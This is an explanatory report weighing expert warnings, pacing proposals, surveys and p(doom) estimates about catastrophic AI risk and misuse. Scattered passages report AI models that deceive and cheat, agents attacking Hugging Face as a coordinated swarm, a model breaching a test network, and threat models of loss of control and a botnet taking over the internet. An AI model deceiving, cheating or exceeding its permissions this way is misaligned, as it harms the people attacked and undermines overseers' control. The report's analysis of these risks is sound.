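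Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but was more worried about accidental misuse in the short term. The Hugging Face break-in prompted him to discuss the speed of development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. Hardening protects against attacks no matter who orders them, so his remark applies to misuse too. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", but was thinking more about control than misuse.

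Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, usually names two worries: people who use AI to cause harm, and systems that become harder to control as they act more independently. In 2025 he declined to estimate the probability of doom, calling it only "non-zero". By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. Such a short forecast makes both worries more urgent, though it doesn't make either more likely to come true.

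In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They saw "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Pachocki signed, as did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement is about control, but Dawn Song, a security researcher, added a comment that AI agents without proper safeguards could enable large-scale cyberattacks.

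*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) gives one of the clearer lists of extreme risks: capabilities advance faster than society can keep up, humanity loses control of superhuman systems, and checks on power erode within and between states, companies and branches of government. The third risk includes a ruler or executive using obedient AI to take over, a form of misuse that most public statements leave out.

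### Amodei's plan to slow down

No head of a leading company has set out a more detailed proposal than Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls on companies, including Anthropic, to slow the improvement of their models. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compares studying them to trying to learn human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and attack networks, so researchers can now study these dangers directly. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

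Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind:

- AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. That could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.
- The agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

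The essay lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers of AI, but both of these reasons are about controlling AI. But the botnet would be just as destructive if a criminal ordered it, and the damage would be many times California's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. Amodei's forecast is therefore relevant to misuse if a criminal can get a model that capable and keep it obedient.

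The September plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

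In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and it is possible to build AI safely. Amodei proposed that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pacing of frontier AI in general. In full recursive self-improvement, models build their successors, and those build theirs, without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

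The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic is trying a much shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

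The mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude would take AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days before the end. The same arithmetic shows how much more the legal version could do:

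| Waiting period | Delay over six generations | Most times a year that a new model could start work on its successor |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 4 |

The proposed legal period would add one to one and a half years, about the extra time Amodei asked for in September. Anthropic's experiment would add less than three months. Both delays are upper limits for six generations, because a company could keep improving its methods with older models while it waited. The last column matters more if generations become very short. A 90-day wait would only slightly delay a company that needs a year to produce a new model, but it would severely restrict one that could do it in a month.

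Häggström's larger objection is moral. Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who is going 90 km/h and offers to slow to 85, when the only sensible thing is to stop.

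This disagreement is partly about what would happen after one company stopped. Häggström supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it in reply. A stop could do far more good than the delay alone if it shocked governments into acting. But if competitors took over Anthropic's customers and staff, the world might get the same systems a little later from companies that care less about safety. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. Conitzer goes further and argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out.

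The waiting period would not stop customers from misusing a new model, because it restricts only what the company does with the model in its own research. It would give defenders more time by delaying more dangerous successors, but a state that had stolen the model would not follow the restriction.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario about runaway AI, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to be ready.

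### The Future of Life Institute's charge against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks, attacked Anthropic for warning about recursive self-improvement while pursuing it. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced a joint statement opposing the company's "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories include psychologist Steven Pinker, writer Rutger Bregman and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of telling the public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while boasting to investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage".

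Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wrote that "most experts believe" that if AI systems are allowed to improve themselves or build their successors autonomously, people will lose the ability to monitor, understand or control them, which would threaten billions of lives. The institute cites no survey for this, and the published surveys don't establish it. In the best-known one, researchers typically put the probability of extinction or something similar from AI in general at 5% to 10%. The survey didn't cover what would happen if AI systems built their successors alone. Researchers might well give a higher figure for that, so Aguirre's claim could be true.

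The individual warnings don't supply the missing evidence either. The 1,171 employees described a real risk but didn't say they expected it to happen. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic whom the institute quotes to support its position, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10%. A person can find that intolerable and still expect humanity to survive. Signing the joint statement also doesn't imply agreement with Aguirre. Pinker, for one, has long been sceptical that AI threatens human existence, and someone can object to one company's political influence for other reasons.

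The accusation of inconsistency is stronger than the claim about experts. Anthropic wrote in June that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. In early November it wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, judging by expected progress. Amodei argues that a company has more influence over the rest of the industry's safety practices when it leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. His argument is coherent, but a company that wanted to lead for other reasons would also make it.

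### Sceptics of the technology and of its speed

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has bluntly dismissed the fear of extinction. He called the idea that AI might threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, and told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that it was "complete B.S." LeCun argues that making language models larger won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world, remember poorly and can't really plan. He thinks developers will need a different design, and expects them to build objectives and guardrails into it from the start. He also argues that the wish to dominate comes from humans' evolution as social animals, not from intelligence.

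Later evidence has undercut LeCun's claim about planning. Agents based on language models planned and carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and one model broke through AISI's well-defended test network in all twelve attempts. LeCun could still be right that such systems will fall short of general intelligence, but an attacker doesn't need general intelligence to shut down a hospital. The point about domination has held up better, but it offers no reassurance about misuse, because the wish to dominate can come from the person using the AI.

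In a 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun said that if someone deliberately built a dangerous AI system, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies. He is predicting that defence will outmatch offence, which is much more plausible for software than for biology.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts the technology almost as much as LeCun but worries more about its use. In March 2022 he argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". A year later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and wrote that the risk from AI is not the same as the risk from AGI. Mediocre AI in the wrong hands can spread disinformation or help criminals, and an unreliable system can do harm because people trust it too much. Marcus thinks extinction is very unlikely, partly because people are so numerous and widely scattered.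 In July 2025 he raised his estimate of the chance of doom from about 1% to about 3%, mainly because of concern about Elon Musk's power and recklessness.

Progress since 2022 is strong evidence against Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. But his position shows that the argument about misuse doesn't depend on forecasts of superintelligence. He raised his estimate of the risk because of a person's conduct rather than a machine's ability.

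Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades rather than years. They argue that a new method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work, and that each stage can only go so fast. Factories took roughly 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to be most cautious where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine, and they think people can keep control of AI with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

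This forecast is hard to refute with test scores, because they measure progress in the laboratory, which is only the first stage of the process. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast is therefore compatible with the forecast. The forecast is weaker for users who skip the slow stages. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can do this, and AI companies were using AI to write most of their code within about two years. If the most consequential use of AI is improving AI, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay that use much.

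*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives forecasts from a broader group, and most of them also fall far short of the company leaders' talk of imminent superintelligence. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, roughly four times the level at the time of the survey, but individual forecasts varied widely. The report dates from November 2025, near the start of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so the same experts might expect more now.

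### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics doubt the warnings because of who makes them. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Costly safety rules may burden small competitors more than large ones, and an agreement to slow down could protect whoever is ahead. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. After Amodei's September essay, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the new calls were a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed them as a "Cold War tactic".

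Anthropic's 14-day wait fits this suspicion, since it does the company little harm, but the suspicion explains the behaviour of individual researchers less well. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and, in a post quoted by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Coxon added that executives tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible, which is the opposite of what you would expect if the warnings were marketing. Russell and Bengio are academics, and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence many years before companies could sell chatbots.

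The critics have interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta while it was giving away model weights, and then founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Marcus has built a public career on criticising the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares lead an institute that raises money to prevent the disaster they predict, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for the policies its statements support. These interests are a reason to check what people say, particularly when the evidence is private, but they don't make any of it false, since a company could exaggerate a danger for profit and the danger could still be real.

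### What surveys have found

Surveys reduce the influence of a few famous people, but many invitees don't reply, and small changes in wording can change the result. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences, and got 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, and its title describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

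The most quoted figure still comes from the 2023 round, in which about 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts asked one group of 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

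AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by saying that the survey asked about such outcomes in four different ways and got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three questions and 10% for the fourth. The fourth asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different researchers answered each question, and many people choose round numbers, but the higher median for the narrower question suggests that the answers are rough impressions. Subtracting one median from another therefore can't show what the researchers thought about misuse.

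Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, objected that the survey's questions presuppose existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A questionnaire that dwells on extinction may lead respondents to take the idea more seriously, and researchers who find it silly may not reply.

A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" More than 4,000 researchers from over 90 countries replied, about 4% of those invited. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded that, on the whole, researchers weren't concerned. The two surveys can be reconciled, since someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.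 The open question didn't measure how likely researchers think a disaster is.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines people who would accept a slightly slower pace with people who want a halt. It also doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, since a researcher who put the risk at 3% could reasonably want to slow down.

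The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals, including retired senior officers and former under secretaries. Most respondents put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, though this doesn't invalidate it. Because the result depends on how much risk each person tolerates, two people could give the same answer but estimate very different probabilities of catastrophe.

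Forecasts of misuse alone are rarer and less dramatic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Some experts gave higher figures because they expected AI to strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The extra cybercrime losses would be serious but nowhere near the end of civilisation. The forecast about democracies is more alarming, and it concerns a kind of misuse that gets far less attention than bioweapons.

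### Why probabilities of doom are hard to compare

People often call these estimates "p(doom)", as if everyone were estimating the same thing. They differ in the outcome, the period and the causes that count:

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Catastrophe, whether AI or people cause it | Human-level AI within a decade | About 20% |
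| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | "We all die" | None given | About 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given | 5% (median) |

Amodei's 25% is hard to compare with Hinton's 10% to 20% because Amodei's outcome could include a disaster that most people survive. In 2023 Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25%, which he said covered models going wrong, people or states misusing them, and conflicts that AI might provoke. If Hubinger's 10% risk recurred every decade, it would add up to about 27% over 30 years, above Hinton's upper figure of 20%.

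The figure reported as an expert's p(doom) can depend on which outcome a journalist chooses. In April 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that period at 46%.

Some estimates are also conditional. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that people build superintelligence by 2035, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they do, the overall chance by that route is 10%. That person could honestly answer "25%" to one interviewer and "10%" to another. Hinton has given two estimates for a different reason. In 2024 he said that the risk seemed higher than 50% to him personally, but that he gave a lower range to account for colleagues who disagree.

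Risk estimates can count AI misuse entirely under other categories. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong goals and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If a terrorist used an obedient AI system to design a plague, the catastrophe would fall under pandemics and not under Ord's figure for AI.

The form of the answer can affect estimates more than any of this. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023 that people's median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", it was about 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a forum post, which works out at about 1 in 15 million. Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's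 average estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the speakers began, about three times the average among researchers in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. There are no past cases of extinction from AI, nobody has a tested theory of how it would happen, and a forecaster who is good at predicting elections may be no good at predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are imprecise, and a government can't sensibly average 5% and 15% as if they were two measurements. But governments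 can't wait for a reliable number before setting policy, and treating the lack of one as a probability of zero would be just as unjustified.
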